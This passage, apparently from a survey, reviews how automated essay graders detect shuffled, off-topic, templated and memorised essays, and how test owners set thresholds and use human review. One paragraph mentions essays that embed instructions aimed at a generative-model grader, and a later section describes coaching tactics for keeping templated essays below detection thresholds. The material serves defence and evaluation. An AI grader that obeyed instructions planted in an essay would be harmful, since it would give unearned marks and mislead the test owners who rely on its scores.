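The third row shows the main advantage of using a gap. A plain cut-off on coherence would flag weak honest essays first, but here their low essay scores keep them from being flagged. The fourth row shows the drawback. An essay with a score of 0.50 can never have a gap above 0.60, however badly someone shuffles it. The researchers shuffled only high-scoring essays, so their results don't show how often this happens.

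| System | QWK on ordinary essays | Ranking accuracy, own shuffles | Ranking accuracy, all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent scorer alone | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Coherence network alone | | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Separately trained networks, outputs combined | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.567 |
| Joint system | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |
| Joint system, separate word vectors | 0.720 | 0.741 | 0.753 |
| Joint system, shuffled essays marked 0 | 0.449 | | |

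(Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which an original essay outscores a shuffled one.)

The scorer alone did slightly worse than chance at ranking originals above their shuffles. The joint system did much better, and its small loss of QWK was not statistically significant. The joint system also beat the coherence network alone in the last column, which matters most for a grader that uses one threshold for all essays. The coherence network is so good at ranking essays above their own shuffles partly because the researchers picked the version that did best on that task.

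The joint system wrongly flagged 0.382 percent of the ordinary ASAP essays, or about 50 out of 12,976. With separate word vectors the rate was 1 percent, and the wrongly flagged essays were longer, averaging 426 words compared with 340.

Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe don't report what share of the shuffled essays the system caught, but the ranking accuracy gives an idea. A flagged essay scores 0, so the original wins the comparison. For unflagged essays, the scorer decides, and it is right about 43 to 50 percent of the time. If r is the share that the system flags, then

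r + (1 − r) × 0.43 = 0.77

and r is 0.60. With 0.50 in place of 0.43, r is 0.54. So the system probably missed at least 40 percent of the shuffled essays. The threshold explains this, because if it equals the average gap among shuffled essays, then about half of them will have a smaller gap. A lower threshold would have caught more, at the cost of more false flags.

The system was tested on new essays, but their sentences were shuffled at random, just as in training. Shuffled paragraphs would probably be harder to catch. An essay with 20 sentences in five paragraphs has 18 windows, and shuffling the paragraphs disturbs only about six of them. If undisturbed windows score 0.80 and disturbed ones 0.15, the coherence score falls from 0.80 to 0.57. If the essay score is 0.85, the gap between the two scores is 0.28, well below the threshold in the example.

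### Why marking shuffled essays zero spoiled the grader

When Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe tried the obvious way to teach a grader about shuffling, giving it shuffled essays marked 0 in training, its QWK on ordinary essays fell to 0.449 (last row of the table). They explain that the training marks biased the system towards predicting zeros.

The training set suggests why the damage was so large. It included four shuffled copies of each high-scoring essay, each with a target of 0. Suppose the scorer, which averages over all the words, can't distinguish an essay with the top mark of 1.0 from its copies. The prediction with the smallest squared error for all five texts is then the mean of their targets, 0.2. An average essay with a mark of 0.6 has no shuffled copies, so its prediction stays at 0.6, and the best essays would score below average ones. The real network can't have ignored word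 order completely, or QWK would have fallen further.

When shuffled essays keep the mark of the original, the original and its four shuffles all have a target of 1.0, so the conflict disappears. The extra copies only give good essays more influence on training. Even so, using all ten shuffles of each essay instead of four made the scores on ordinary essays worse and hardly affected detection.

### Feeding three scores into a final model

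Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, lower a deceptive essay's score instead of flagging it. The final score should be close to 0.

In the first stage, BERT turns each sentence into a vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Three recurrent networks of the same design then read the sentence vectors in order, and each outputs a number from 0 to 1:

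- The semantic score predicts the human mark from the essay alone.
- The coherence score has the human mark as its target for original essays and 0 for shuffled ones.
- The relevance score comes from a network that reads the prompt first and then the essay. Its target is the human mark if the essay belongs to the prompt, and 0 if the essay comes from another prompt.

All three networks use only the state after the last sentence. Liu, Xu and Zhu found that this worked better than averaging the states. Taghipour and Ng had found it much worse, but their network processed hundreds of words, while these process a few dozen sentences at most.

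In the second stage, gradient-boosted decision trees combine the three scores with handcrafted features: number of grammar errors, essay length, mean and variance of word and sentence length, number of clauses, and vocabulary size. The target for a deceptive essay is again 0.

This target didn't ruin the system as it had the recurrent scorer, probably because the trees have an input that separates the two kinds of essay. A tree can learn a rule such as "if the coherence score is below 0.2, predict 0" without changing its predictions for other essays.

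To test the system, Liu, Xu and Zhu added one deceptive essay with a correct mark of 0 for every original.

| System | Shuffled essays added | Off-prompt essays added | Both kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic score only | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Hand-made features only | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.651 | 0.883 | 0.709 |

These are QWK values, but they aren't comparable with the usual ones, because half of the correct marks are 0. Suppose that the honest essays' marks have a mean of 6 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the machine's QWK on them is 0.77, which corresponds to an average squared error of about 1.8. If the machine marks every deceptive essay as if it were honest, its average squared error on those is 6² + 2², or 40. The average over both halves is 20.9, the figure expected by chance is 24, and QWK is 1 − 20.9/24, or 0.13. The same calculation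 gives the other rows:

| Deceptive essays that get a 0 | QWK |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 65% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.87 |
| All | 0.96 |

By this rough measure, the two simpler systems detected almost no deceptive essays, while the full system caught about two-thirds of the shuffled essays and nine in ten of the off-prompt ones. The calculation assumes that a deceptive essay gets either 0 or an ordinary mark, and that the system never lowers an honest essay's mark by mistake. Its results are consistent with a plot of the scores for both kinds of deceptive essay, in which more than 82 percent were in the bottom fifth of the scale.

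Shuffled essays were also harder to learn. The relevance network needed 3 passes through the training data and the coherence network 120. Liu, Xu and Zhu attribute this to the huge number of possible shuffles, since every pass used new ones. Off-prompt essays are also easier to recognise because they use different vocabulary and, in ASAP, often differ in length.

They shuffled every essay in the collection, including short answers of a few sentences, and counted any score above 0 as an error. The participants in Kabra and colleagues' survey were much more lenient and took off only part of the mark.

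With its coherence and relevance scores removed, the system reached a QWK of 0.773 on the original essays alone, better than the 0.761 of Taghipour and Ng's best combination of networks. Liu, Xu and Zhu don't report how well the system grades honest essays with those scores included, so the effect of the protection on grading accuracy is unknown.

As in 2018, the tests included only kinds of trick that were also in the training data. The off-prompt essays in training and testing also came from the same eight ASAP prompts, so the relevance network may have learned to recognise the other seven topics instead of comparing the essay with its prompt.

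### Flagging essays that differ from the training essays

Collecting examples of every possible trick is impractical. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (Das, Vadi and Yadav, 2024) therefore trains a model only on honest essays and flags anything too different from them.

Their grader is a fine-tuned BERT with two outputs. One is a raw score, and the other is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. Training reduces the squared error of the final score plus a penalty on low scaling factors:

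loss = mean of (human mark − final score)² − 0.6 × mean of log(scaling factor)

The scaling factor doesn't decide which essays to flag. Its purpose is to improve what BERT learns about honest essays. On ASAP it raised the average F1 for detection from 0.83 to 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged essays that are deceptive) with recall (the share of deceptive essays that the system catches):

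F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To decide which essays to flag, the system measures the Mahalanobis distance between an essay's vector and the centre of the training essays for the same prompt. Unlike ordinary distance, it takes into account how much the training essays vary in each direction. In its squared form, which the system uses, it is

D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the essay's vector and μ is the mean of the training vectors. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.

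With only two numbers per essay, the formula becomes

D = (v₂a² − 2cab + v₁b²) / (v₁v₂ − c²)

where a and b are the essay's differences from the mean, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two numbers, and c is their covariance. Suppose the first number measures how much an essay discusses cars and the second how much it discusses streets. Both have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Essays that say more about cars usually say more about streets too, so the covariance is 3.

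| | Cars | Streets | Ordinary distance from the mean | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 7 | 7 | 2.83 | (16 − 24 + 16)/7 = 1.14 |
| Essay B | 7 | 3 | 2.83 | (16 + 24 + 16)/7 = 8.00 |

Essays A and B are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Essay A follows the usual pattern, but essay B discusses cars a lot and streets very little, which few training essays do. A threshold of 5 would flag only essay B.

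The real system calculates D separately for each layer of BERT and adds up the results, because different layers represent different aspects of language, from word choice to meaning. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes an earlier method for images that also measures distance layer by layer but learns a weight for each layer, which a plain sum doesn't require. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes measuring distance either to the nearest of several class centres or to a single centre for all the data. The essay system uses a single centre, so excellent and poor essays on a prompt share it.

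Estimating Σ takes a lot of essays. BERT's standard version has 768 numbers per layer, and a covariance matrix of that size has no inverse unless it comes from more than 768 essays. One ASAP prompt and all the prompts in the study's second collection each had fewer than 600 training essays. A program can use an approximate inverse instead, but the paper doesn't describe its workaround. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses the distance to spot unfamiliar user requests and notes that the method works well when the dataset is large enough.

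### Three ways to handle off-prompt essays

Das, Vadi and Yadav tested the system on ASAP and on essays of about 235 words from nine prompts of a commercial writing test. They also built two comparison systems that trained on off-prompt essays. The first learned to give these essays a mark of 0, and it flagged any essay with a low score. The second learned to score essays and, at the same time, to flag off-prompt ones through a separate output. The off-prompt test essays came from prompts that neither system had trained on.

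| System | Trained on off-prompt essays | F1, ASAP | F1, commercial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of 0, low score as the warning | Yes | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Separate output | Yes | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Word overlap with the prompt (Louis and Higgins) | No | 0.55 | 0.68 |

(The figures are averages over the prompts.)

This is the most direct comparison of the two designs, and the separate output worked better than the lowered mark. Averaged over the prompts, the first system caught only about half of the off-prompt essays on ASAP and 62 percent on the commercial test. On one narrative ASAP prompt it caught 11 percent. It had learned to mark down the off-prompt essays in its training set, but on many prompts it failed to do the same for off-prompt essays on new subjects.

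The figures for the distance method are probably somewhat optimistic, because Das, Vadi and Yadav appear to have used the test essays to set the threshold. They chose it to balance precision and recall, which requires labelled off-prompt essays. The system also flags more honest essays than the 2018 one. If each ASAP test included 100 off-prompt essays, the published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged 1 to 10 percent of honest essays, depending on the prompt.

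They then tried six other kinds of deceptive essay. The system had trained on none of them.

| Type of deception | Recall, ASAP | Recall, commercial test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a famous speech added | 75% | 74% |
| Middle replaced with text on another prompt | 91% | 91% |
| Sentences repeated | 99% | 86% |
| BABEL essay | 100% | 93% |
| Essay written by GPT-2 | 95% | 97% |
| Essay written by GPT-Neo | 90% | 97% |

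Precision was close to recall in every case. The system missed a quarter of the essays with added speeches. Essays with very many speech sentences were among the hardest to detect, even though they contain the most irrelevant text. The researchers don't explain this. One possible reason is that the distance measures how strange a text is, and a long passage from a speech is fluent, ordinary English. The system also struggled to detect essays in which the program had repeated only a few sentences.

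The last two rows point to the same limitation. The GPT models wrote those essays for the correct prompts, and the system flagged them because they differed from students' essays, whether or not they were relevant. For the same reason, it could flag an honest essay with an unusual approach, such as the grandmother's story in answer to the question about cars. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are very old models that often wander off the subject, so these results are weak evidence about essays from current models.

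Das, Vadi and Yadav did not test shuffled essays. Wang, Hu and Zhao found that fully shuffling the text hardly changed the scores from BERT and similar encoders, so it may not much change the vectors used to compute those scores either.

### Tricks left out of training

The clearest test of whether training on deceptive answers helps against new tricks comes from medicine. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a grader for questions such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?" The grader finds the most similar answer that a human has already marked and copies that mark. The researchers generated three kinds of deceptive answer. They trained the grader first on all three, then on two at a time, testing it on the third. The table shows the share of deceptive answers that the grader accepted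 as correct.

| Trick | No training on tricks | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the patient's case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Several diagnoses, some of them wrong | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on other tricks helped a great deal against the two more successful tricks but not at all against copied words. Accuracy on real answers hardly changed. The grader probably benefits because it compares each answer with similar ones, so thousands of extra wrong answers make it more likely that a strange answer's closest match is a wrong one. The result may not carry over to essays, because an essay scorer doesn't work this way and these answers are too short to shuffle.

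GPT-4, which had no such training, accepted 11 percent of the copied words, 3 percent of the summaries and 1 percent of the mixed diagnoses, in samples of 100 each. Its accuracy on real answers was 93 percent.

Researchers disagree about how well this kind of training works. In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) found that it made graders of short answers considerably more robust, though it did not solve the problem completely. Singla and colleagues nevertheless cite that paper when they call the training ineffective against deceptive essays. Kabra and colleagues, who retrained essay scorers on altered answers with reduced marks, saw only slight improvement. The results may differ because a short answer is simply right or wrong, while a damaged essay may still deserve some marks.

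Singla and colleagues preferred separate detectors and built two. The first looks for the short strings of words that push scores up or down. It uses each word's contribution to the score, because words in these strings contribute about three times as much as ordinary ones. The detector was right 94.3 percent of the time on a test set in which half the essays contained such a string, and none of those strings had appeared in training.

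The second detector learns only from ordinary essays. GPT-2 measures how predictable each essay is, and an isolation forest flags unusual values. The forest splits the data at random points, and an unusual value ends up alone after only a few splits. On three representative prompts, this detector accepted at least 99 percent of normal essays and caught 98 to 100 percent of shuffled essays, all BABEL essays and 80 to 83 percent of essays with substituted words. The researchers had shuffled individual words as well as sentences, which helps explain the high detection rate for shuffled essays. Scrambled words are far easier to detect than reordered sentences, because sentence order has only a small effect on GPT-2's predictions.

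The researchers then paid 20 test takers and asked three language-testing experts to fool a testing company's grader. The detectors caught 92 percent of essays using most kinds of trick, including nonsense, repetition and invented words, but only 52 percent of essays with bad grammar or partial copies of the question. Both are hard to penalise because honest writers also make grammar mistakes and often restate the question. The participants had seen the researchers' list of tricks, so the test was not fully independent.

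### A separate detector in a live test

Pearson, which runs an English test for people who want to study, work or settle abroad, also keeps detection separate from scoring. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's detector for templates, which are memorised essays with gaps for words from the prompt. Templated essays are fluent, well ordered and at least superficially relevant, so they would pass most of the checks in earlier sections.

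The researchers' program compares the essay with the prompt and with a list of known template fragments, allowing for small changes in wording. It then counts the words that match neither and calculates their share of the essay. A random forest uses these and similar measures to decide whether the essay relies heavily on a template. The researchers chose this approach over fine-tuning an encoder because a fine-tuned encoder tends to memorise the templates in its training data and miss new ones. When staff find a new template, they can add it to the list without retraining the forest.

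On 106 test essays, the detector flagged 32 of the 55 that human experts had labelled as heavily templated, a recall of 58 percent, and none of the other 51. With only 51 essays in that second group, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Some of the missed essays used templates that were not on the list. The design doesn't detect new templates by itself, though it makes responding to them easier.

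## Setting thresholds, reviewing flagged essays and keeping up with new tactics

A detector such as Pearson's outputs a number. Before using it in a live test, the test's owner has to decide how high the number must be to raise a flag, who reads the flagged essays and what happens to their marks.

### Where the checks sit

A live scoring system takes in the text, computes measures from it and turns them into a score. *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes filters that can follow each of these steps.

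When the text arrives, a filter can look for blank answers, random keystrokes, other languages, off-topic text, copies of the question and memorised material. After the language analysis, a filter can catch software failures, such as when a parser (a program that works out the grammar of a sentence) can't analyse what a learner has written. After scoring, the system can send the score to a human if its estimated uncertainty is high.

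Deceptive essays rarely make a component fail, so the first filter has to catch most of them. Yoon and colleagues note that these essays may only shift some measures slightly and raise the score.

Checking early also matters when a generative model does the scoring, because an essay can contain an instruction to the model. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests adding such essays to the fine-tuning data with a mark of 0, then documenting how the model scores them. This needs care, because training on shuffled essays marked 0 ruined the recurrent scorer in the 2018 study.

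When ETS uses e-rater in a high-stakes test, the first filter is a person:

1. A human rater reads the essay. If it is off topic or gibberish, a second human decides what to do with it, and e-rater never scores it.
2. A program rejects text whose sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech is too odd to be English.
3. E-rater flags essays that differ too much from its training essays, for example in length or vocabulary. It also flags essays for which one of its components reports unreliable output.
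4. A human decides the score of each flagged essay.

Yoon and colleagues counted the flags in more than 2 million essays from an English proficiency test with scores from 0 to 5.

| Filter | Share of essays | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| Not English (automatic) | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| Too different from training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| Unreliable component | 0.06% | 1.09 |

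More than 90 percent of the automatic flags were for essays that differed from the training essays. Their final scores averaged 2.65, so many must have been ordinary work. ETS sets this filter cautiously, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes flags reasonable essays. The 0.02 percent figure doesn't show how well the language filter would work alone, because a human had already removed most of the gibberish.

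ETS kept its filters for unusual essays separate, rather than training a single classifier to find every kind, so that each filter could have its own threshold and consequence. In a practice test with no human raters, for instance, the system can either withhold the score or report it with a warning.

### What e-rater's flags react to

An ETS patent by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Systems and methods for treatment of aberrant responses*, describes how such flags can work.

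| Flag | Measure | Raises a flag when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Too much repetition | Different content words divided by all content words | Low |
| No key concept | The same ratio | High |
| Irrelevant to the prompt | Cosine similarity of essay and prompt | Low |
| Restates the prompt | The same similarity | High |
| Off topic | Use of words typical of essays on this prompt | Low |
| Unexpected topic | Rank of the essay's own prompt among reference prompts | Outside the top few |
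| Too short or too long | Words and sentences | Low or high |
| No identifiable organization | Recognised transitions, such as main point to conclusion | Low |
| Too many problems | Errors per word, unusual word lengths | High |

For the repetition and similarity flags, the program calculates z, the number of standard deviations between the essay's value and the mean for a set of reference essays.

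The car essay from the earlier sections has 18 content words, 14 of them different, so its ratio is 0.78. Pasting it in twice doubles the content words to 36 but adds no new ones, so the ratio falls to 0.39. If the reference essays have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the original has a z of 1.0 and the doubled version has a z of −3.9, which a threshold of −3 would flag. Long essays naturally reuse more words than short ones, so the reference essays should be similar in length to the essay being checked.

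Shuffling the sentences leaves almost every measure in the table unchanged. Only the organization flag could change, if the program no longer recognised the essay's transitions.

The test's owner can make some flags "fatal", meaning that a single one stops machine scoring, and let others count only in combination. Essays that pass get a second check, in which a regression predicts how far the machine's score would be from a human's. If the predicted gap is large, the system refers the essay to a human reader.

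*Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) tested whether e-rater's flags identified essays that the machine was likely to score differently from human raters. Some flags did this more consistently than others across measures and tasks. On three of the four tasks, the essays were relatively easy for e-rater to score. A tester should therefore check each flag separately on each task, and drop those that mostly pick out essays the machine already scores well.

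### How many flags are right

Suppose that 100,000 people take a test and 200 of them submit deceptive essays. Suppose also that the check screening the essays has 80 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, close to the 2018 joint system's 0.382 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 399 | 99,401 | 99,800 |
| Total | 559 | 99,441 | 100,000 |

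Only 160 of the 559 flags are right, or 29 percent. In general,

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of essays that are deceptive, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Honest essays outnumber deceptive ones by about 500 to 1 here, so even a tiny error rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. If 5,000 of the essays were deceptive instead, the same check would make 4,000 right flags and 380 wrong ones, a precision of 91 percent.

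If every flagged essay automatically gets a zero, 399 honest writers lose their marks. Having people review all 559 flagged essays takes about 47 hours at five minutes each, and reviewers also make mistakes. If they clear 95 percent of the honest essays and confirm 90 percent of the deceptive ones, 20 honest writers get a zero instead of 399, and the test catches 144 deceptive essays instead of 160. Human review is clearly the better choice for a test that decides who gets a university place or a visa.

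The alternative is to raise the threshold. The first and last rows below are invented, but they show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Deceptive essays caught | Honest essays flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.02% | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.4% | 160 | 399 | 29% |
| Loose | 95% | 3% | 190 | 2,994 | 6% |

The strict threshold wrongs as few honest writers as human review does, but it catches 44 fewer deceptive essays.

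Yoon and colleagues report such a trade-off in a speaking practice test. Adding a rule for answers that the speech recogniser had probably misheard raised recall from 80 to 90 percent but lowered precision from 83 to 66 percent. The new filter also flagged 4 percent of the answers that human raters could score. Nobody was there to score those answers, so the speakers got no score. Each flag can also cost the test's owner money for extra marking, a free retest or a refund.

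Strict thresholds are hard to verify. If a check catches 160 gamed essays, it can wrongly flag only about 8 of 99,800 honest ones, or one in 12,000, for 95 percent of its flags to be right. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, a tester would need to run the check on about 36,000 honest essays without a single false flag.

Recall is even harder to measure in a live test. Staff read the flagged essays, so they soon learn how many flags are wrong. But the 40 missed essays are among 99,441 others, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. A tester can submit known deceptive essays to the system and count how many it flags, but this measures recall only for tricks the tester already knows.

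### Pearson's template detector

Pearson's English test, PTE Academic, has had automatic rules against irrelevant answers since 2009. A "content gatekeeper" gives the whole answer a zero if it is completely off topic. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports that templates eventually became good enough to pass. Even an expert can find a generic essay relevant to a specific topic when reading it on its own.

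Pearson's researchers built a list of templates by having a program compare large numbers of answers and extract the passages they shared. Staff then removed phrases that any organised essay might contain, such as "in conclusion". They could trace every remaining template to a test preparation website or forum.

The detector that Samant and colleagues describe cuts these templates into fragments so it can also recognise an essay assembled from several of them. It allows for small changes in wording by using Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

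Take the prompt "Towns should limit car use. Do you agree?" and this invented answer:

> One of the most debated issues of today's world is whether towns should limit car use. My street was quiet only when the road closed. In view of these arguments the benefits are too great to ignore.

If the first 11 words and the whole last sentence match template fragments, 23 of the 37 words come from templates. Another five come from the prompt. The detector's six measures are the counts and shares below.

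| Words that match | Count | Share of answer |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 14 | 38% |
| No part of the prompt | 32 | 86% |
| Neither | 9 | 24% |

The random forest turns these numbers into a score, and by default the detector flags any essay that scores at least 0.8. The measures don't depend on the meaning or order of the nine remaining words, so the detector can't detect whether they answer the question.

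Experts labelled 319 answers as having little or no templating, some, or a lot. Only a lot of templating counted as a reason to flag an answer.

| Answers | Heavily templated, flagged | Others, flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (213) | 78 of 110 | 4 of 103 | 95.1% | 70.9% |
| Test (106) | 32 of 55 | 0 of 51 | 100% | 58.2% |

All four false positives in the training set contained some templated language. Many of the missed essays contained less of it than those the detector flagged confidently, and the experts had judged them more strictly than the detector did.

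The detector's perfect precision in the test is weak evidence about live use, because it can't rule out a false positive rate of about 6 percent. That rate would mean almost 6,000 wrong flags in the 100,000-person exam above. Half of the test answers were also heavily templated, and high precision is much harder to reach when deceptive essays are rare. Pearson therefore takes a further sample of recent live answers, counts how many the detector flags at various thresholds, and has people check some of the flagged answers before choosing a threshold.

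Those checks depend on human judgement, which varies. In a separate exercise, two raters labelled each of 4,000 answers as templated or not.

| | Second rater: not templated | Second rater: templated |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: not templated | 698 | 443 |
| First rater: templated | 467 | 2,392 |

The two raters agreed on 77 percent of the answers. Raters who used the two labels as often as these two did would have agreed on 59 percent by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only moderate, at (0.7725 − 0.5897) / (1 − 0.5897), or 0.446. When the first rater found no template, the second found one 39 percent of the time.

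Samant and colleagues explain that raters who meet a template for the first time usually give the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognise the template only after several near-identical essays. Reviewers should therefore see the matching template next to the flagged essay. The same labelling exercise also suggests that one reviewer is too few for a decision as serious as giving a zero. Raters agreed more on the two extreme labels than on the middle one, but Pearson has since deleted the data, so no figure is available.

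### Detection falls after each release

After Pearson released the first version, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that people had stopped using templates, so they read recent answers and followed social media, where coaches were telling students that "the algorithm had changed" and sharing new templates. Pearson expanded the list and released an updated model. The share of flagged answers jumped and then fell again, as it did after each later release. Pearson has not published the percentages or dates, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a release loses its effect.

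The flag rate can fall because fewer people use templates or because the detector misses more of them. If 5 percent of test takers use templates and the detector catches 60 percent of them, it flags 3 percent of answers. The rate falls to 1.5 percent if half of these people stop using templates, but also if they all switch to new templates and the detector catches only 30 percent of them. Someone has to read recent unflagged answers to tell which happened. Both seem to have happened at Pearson. Coaches found new templates, but online videos also increasingly warned students that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they had to address the question in correct English.

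Comparing answers with each other should reveal a new template before anyone finds it online, if enough people use it. It won't reveal text written for a single student, which appears nowhere online and in nobody else's essay. TOEFL Resources, a blog by a test preparation teacher, describes tutors who write such personal passages for wealthy clients.

ETS concludes in *AI-Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* that screening for off-topic, repetitive and memorised essays must now also cover machine-written ones on tests that forbid them.

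### What the major tests do now

From 2022, Pearson automatically gave a zero to answers whose template score exceeded a threshold. In 2024, Hughes and Clesham announced a further check by human raters. A rater confirms a case only if a significant part of the answer is memorised and the writer's own part also falls short, for example by failing to address the prompt adequately.

Pearson extended human marking in August 2025. *PTE changes 2025* lists seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, in which both a machine and a human mark the content. If they disagree, a second human decides. The *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* adds that a human also reviews the essay's structure and coherence. This review matters for shuffled essays because, according to the guide, Pearson's essay scorer uses latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by their vocabulary and ignores word order.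 An essay still gets no points if it is on a completely different topic, has fewer than 120 words, or contains so much memorised text that it fails to address the prompt properly.

ETS has moved the other way with TOEFL, where a human used to mark every answer. Its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* says that the scoring engine will mark the writing and speaking answers, and that human ratings remain critical because they are used to train the engine. Another ETS document, quoted by TOEFL Resources in *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring*, says that human raters review a sample of the machine-scored answers. In 2013 Zhang, an ETS researcher, considered automated essay scoring too immature to provide the only score on high-stakes tests.

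A random sample is a good way to check the engine's average accuracy, but it catches few individual trick essays. In the base-rate example, a 5 percent sample would contain about two of the 40 missed essays.

The rules for a zero are also narrower in TOEFL than in PTE. Under ETS's *Writing Scoring Guide* (2025), an answer in the online discussion task gets a zero if it is blank, rejects the topic, is not in English, consists of random keystrokes, is entirely copied from the prompt, or is entirely unconnected to it. A memorised essay with the topic filled in is not entirely unconnected, so a marker would have to lower its score through ordinary marking.

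Texas sends 25 percent of answers to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*. These include answers for which the engine has low confidence in its score and answers it gives a condition code, a label for those it can't score normally. A random sample helps make up the rest. The agency planned to keep refining the codes to match human decisions more closely.

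A quota this large also makes it possible to estimate recall. If 100,000 people took a test, and human readers got all 559 flagged essays plus a random selection of the others to fill a 25 percent quota, they would see about a quarter of the unflagged essays, including about 10 of the 40 missed ones. Multiplying that 10 by four gives a fair estimate of the total number missed.

Accounts of the GRE and the Duolingo English Test are older. The latest GRE account is the one Perelman quoted in 2020, when e-rater's score counted towards the final mark. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (2021) listed Duolingo as using no human raters in scoring and ETS as using them for every answer. Such arrangements can change within a few years, as TOEFL's did.

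### When memorised text earns extra marks

Averaging human and machine scores can reward memorised text even if the human rater recognises it. The best-known evidence is the gap (Cohen's d of 0.60) between e-rater and human scores for GRE essays from mainland China. TOEFL Resources, citing ETS research, reports that the effect on TOEFL was smaller, at 0.25, and that Korean writers also benefited, though less.

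ETS's researchers suspected that some of the essays contained memorised passages. A human may recognise such passages as slightly off topic and mark them down, while their grammar and structure raise the e-rater score. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not establish how many of the essays contained memorised text.

Later research on e-rater's scoring is consistent with this. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined these differences across demographic groups on the GRE. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth's summary, e-rater seemed less severe than humans on language errors, gave too much credit for organization and development, and occasionally gave too little for content. Memorised passages are typically well organized but weak on content.

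How much a student gains by fooling the machine depends on the rule for disagreements between human and machine scores. Under the older TOEFL rule, a second human read the essay only if the human and e-rater scores differed by at least 1.5 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Suppose a human gives an essay 3 and e-rater gives it 4. If the two scores count equally, the result is 3.5, and nobody reads the essay again. Under the GRE rule of the time, which counted only human scores, e-rater's higher score would not have raised the result.

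The blog's author also explains how coaches keep essays below the threshold for an off-topic flag. A student learns a few opening sentences with a gap for the topic, such as "[something] can improve our overall physical condition", and a general sentence about health to follow each one. These sentences make up only 15 to 20 percent of the essay, and the student writes the rest. Pearson's experts would probably label such an essay as having some templating, a label that by design does not raise a flag.

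### Who gets flagged by mistake

Weak writers are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged because many checks react to departures from normal text. MY Access!'s *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions* (2026) includes a student's essay on why a character called Walter would be a bad dinner companion. The student leaves out most capitals and full stops but answers the question and gives an example from the story, and nothing in the essay is deceptive. For such essays, the guide usefully suggests looking for places where a full stop could replace "and" or "so".

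Strong writers can also trigger flags. Foltz (2012), in *Improving Reliability of AES*, describes how Pearson's essay scorer sent highly unusual or creative essays to a human. Such a flag does not harm the writer as long as someone is available to read the essay.

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In Louis and Higgins's tests of short opinion prompts, the relevance check's false positive rate was 3.3 times as high for English learners as for graduate applicants. If learners wrote a fifth of the honest essays in the base-rate example and the same ratio applied between them and the other writers, about 45% of the falsely flagged essays would be theirs.

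| | Honest essays | False positive rate | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 19,960 | 0.91% | 182 |
| Other writers | 79,840 | 0.27% | 217 |
| All | 99,800 | 0.40% | 399 |

Learners would receive 46 percent of the wrong flags, though spelling correction could prevent some of them.

Template detectors may have a similar problem, since teachers give learners set phrases for introducing and linking their points. Pearson's staff removed the most common ones from the list, but an essay by a learner who depends on such phrases still contains fewer of the learner's own words for the detector to count. Neither Samant and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues report false-flag rates by writers' first language or level of English, so the size of the difference between these groups in live tests is unknown.

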